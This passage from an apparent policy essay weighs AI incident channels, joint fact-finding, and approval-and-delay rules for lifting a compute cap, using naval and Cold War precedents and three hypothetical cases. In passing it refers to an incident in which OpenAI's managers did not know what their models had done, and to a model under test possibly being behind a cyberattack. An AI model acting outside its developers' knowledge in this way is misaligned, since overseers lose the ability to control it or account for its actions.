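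American naval officers credited the 1972 agreement with a marked fall in dangerous encounters. The two navies kept meeting for the rest of the cold war, which suggests that both found the talks useful. It is harder to show that the agreement prevented a war, since both governments already wanted to avoid one. The agreement also did not stop deliberate acts, such as the bumping of two American ships by Soviet warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

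A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Joint fact-finding is slower, but it can produce an account that both sides accept. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 250 men. Spain, which ruled Cuba, proposed a joint inquiry, but the United States refused and held its own. The American inquiry found that a mine had caused the explosion, while a Spanish inquiry found that it had started inside the ship. By late April the two countries were at war. A 1976 study by Rickover, the critic of the submarine rule, concluded that the explosion had probably started inside.

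Russia and Britain handled a similar shock better. In October 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them, killing two fishermen. Amid talk of war in Britain, the two governments asked admirals from five countries, including their own, to find out what had happened. After four months the commission reported that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. The inquiry was not the only reason the two countries avoided war, because Russia was in no position to fight a second one. The war of 1898 also had other causes, since many Americans already wanted to fight Spain over Cuba.

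### An incident channel for AI

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and scheduled talks on AI for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House announcement as referring to "SI incidents", from President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese announcement as referring to "AI incidents". The difference is probably only in wording, but neither announcement defined an incident.

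Fujimoto and Benz call steps like this confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits. They think it may be too early for full arms control on AI. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have also proposed an agreement on autonomous military systems modelled on the 1972 rules for ships.

A channel can pass on only what the other government knows, and in mid-July OpenAI's own managers did not know what its models had done. For the channel to be useful, developers would have to be required to keep records of what their agents did and to search those records when another country asked. Anthropic's July search suggests that a first answer could come within a day or so but might be incomplete.

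Outside investigators could then check the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an independent report on the OpenAI incident about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. They worked much faster than the admirals of 1905, but still too slowly for a government that must decide within a week whether to retaliate.

### Who may lift a limit

A rule that lets one official lift a limit is fast, and it works even if communications with the capital are poor. The American president, for example, can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. But the decision then depends on what one person believes in the first few hours. Stark's order also shows that an official may settle the question beforehand, without ever asking the civilians in charge.

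Requiring civilian approval deals with that. Since 1975 an American executive order has barred the armed forces from using herbicides or riot control agents such as tear gas in war without the president's advance approval. The law on covert operations also requires the president to sign a written "finding" before an operation starts. In an emergency the written finding can follow within 48 hours, but the decision must be recorded when the president makes it. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened. Congress tightened the law in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan had signed a finding meant to approve an arms shipment retroactively.

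Requiring a leader's signature to lift a limit does not make the facts clearer, though, and a frightened leader will sign. A short delay allows time for better information to arrive. Notifying the other party gives it a chance to explain itself or hand over records before the limit is lifted.

Officers object that giving notice loses the element of surprise, that an attack may continue during the delay, and that the official whose approval they need may be dead or out of reach. Rules of this kind can also have perverse results. In 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress of a "straitjacket" on the use of riot control agents, under which soldiers might be allowed to shoot people but not to use tear gas on them.

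The objection is strong for some limits on use. A ship's crew facing a swarm of drones cannot wait for signed authorisation before switching the guns to automatic targeting, so an agreement would have to permit that kind of defence in advance. The objection is weak for a compute cap, because a three-day delay would add only about a tenth to the 29 days that a training run at the cap took in the breakout example.

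A rough calculation helps to sort the cases. Let *p* be the chance that the first reports are wrong, *r* the chance that the mistake comes to light during the delay, and *L* the loss from giving up the limit by mistake. If the reports are right, each of the *d* days of waiting costs *c*. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × r × L > (1 − p) × c × d

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *r* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and the delay is three days. The left side is 15 and the right side is 2.1*c*, so the delay is worthwhile if *c*, the loss from each day of waiting, is less than about 7. A delay in lifting a compute cap could easily meet this condition, while a ship under attack could lose more than that in an hour.

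The length of the delay matters too. A three-day delay would have been long enough to identify AISI's models, which were identified less than a day after the first alert, but not OpenAI's, which were identified four days after Hugging Face's announcement. A delay also does little when the facts are already clear. In December 1941 nobody doubted who had attacked Pearl Harbor, so *p* was close to zero.

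### A model agreement

Suppose that two countries, A and B, have signed an agreement with these terms:

- Neither may carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, and inspectors visit all declared data centres.
- If one party breaks the cap, the other may carry out a run of the same size.
- Before starting such a run, the head of government must approve it in writing, give the other party reasons and wait three days.
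- Either party may withdraw with four months' notice.

The next three cases are hypothetical. As in the breakout example, each country has 100,000 chips and needs 29 days for a run at the cap.

### Hypothetical case 1: an unattributed cyberattack

Hospitals in A lose access to their patients' records. Investigators trace the attack to a data centre in B, and B denies any part in it.

A cyberattack does not break the compute cap, so it does not release A from the cap. A's leaders could withdraw, but they would have to wait four months, and by then they would probably know much more. Meanwhile they could cut network connections to B, impose sanctions and ask B to search its companies' records. The search might find a model under test, as at OpenAI, or it might find nothing.

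The agreement should survive this case, mainly because it keeps the response to the attack separate from the cap. It could still fail if B denies responsibility in good faith, later has to correct itself, and A takes the correction as proof that B lied.

### Hypothetical case 2: a war over territory

B's army lands on an island that both countries claim. A gives notice of withdrawal the same day, and within a week both have expelled the inspectors.

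Neither has broken the cap, so A is bound until about day 120 and could finish a run at the cap around day 149. If the war ended within five months, no model that A had trained lawfully above the cap would be ready in time to affect it. But A would have to believe that B was waiting too, with no inspectors to confirm it. B could start secretly in the first week and finish in the second month, and A might start early as well for fear of this.

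The rule on approval would not help much, because a leader at war would sign at once. The cap would probably fail, although attacks on power stations and data centres might prevent large training runs anyway. The cap would fail even sooner if the agreement counted expelling inspectors as a breach, because both governments could then claim in the first week that they were no longer bound by it.

### Hypothetical case 3: a secret training run

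B starts a run at the cap in an undeclared data centre. On day 10, A's satellites pick up unusual heat from the building, and A asks for an inspection. A's head of government approves a matching run and notifies B. The notice starts the three-day wait.

If B lets the inspectors in and they find a steelworks, the delay has saved the agreement from a false alarm. If B refuses, A starts its own run on day 13 and finishes on day 42. B finishes on day 29, 13 days ahead. Without the delay, B's lead would have been 10 days.

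The delay therefore sets A back three days, which seems worthwhile for the chance to discover a mistake. The larger problem is that A finishes behind B either way. If a 10-day lead were enough to win a lasting advantage, the prospect of a matching run would not deter B, and A would have to get B's run stopped before day 29. With hidden chips and better algorithms, B might have finished by day 10, before A noticed anything.

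B's refusal would not prove that it was cheating, just as Saddam Hussein's refusal did not prove that he was. A's leaders would have to decide on day 13 without knowing whether B was cheating.
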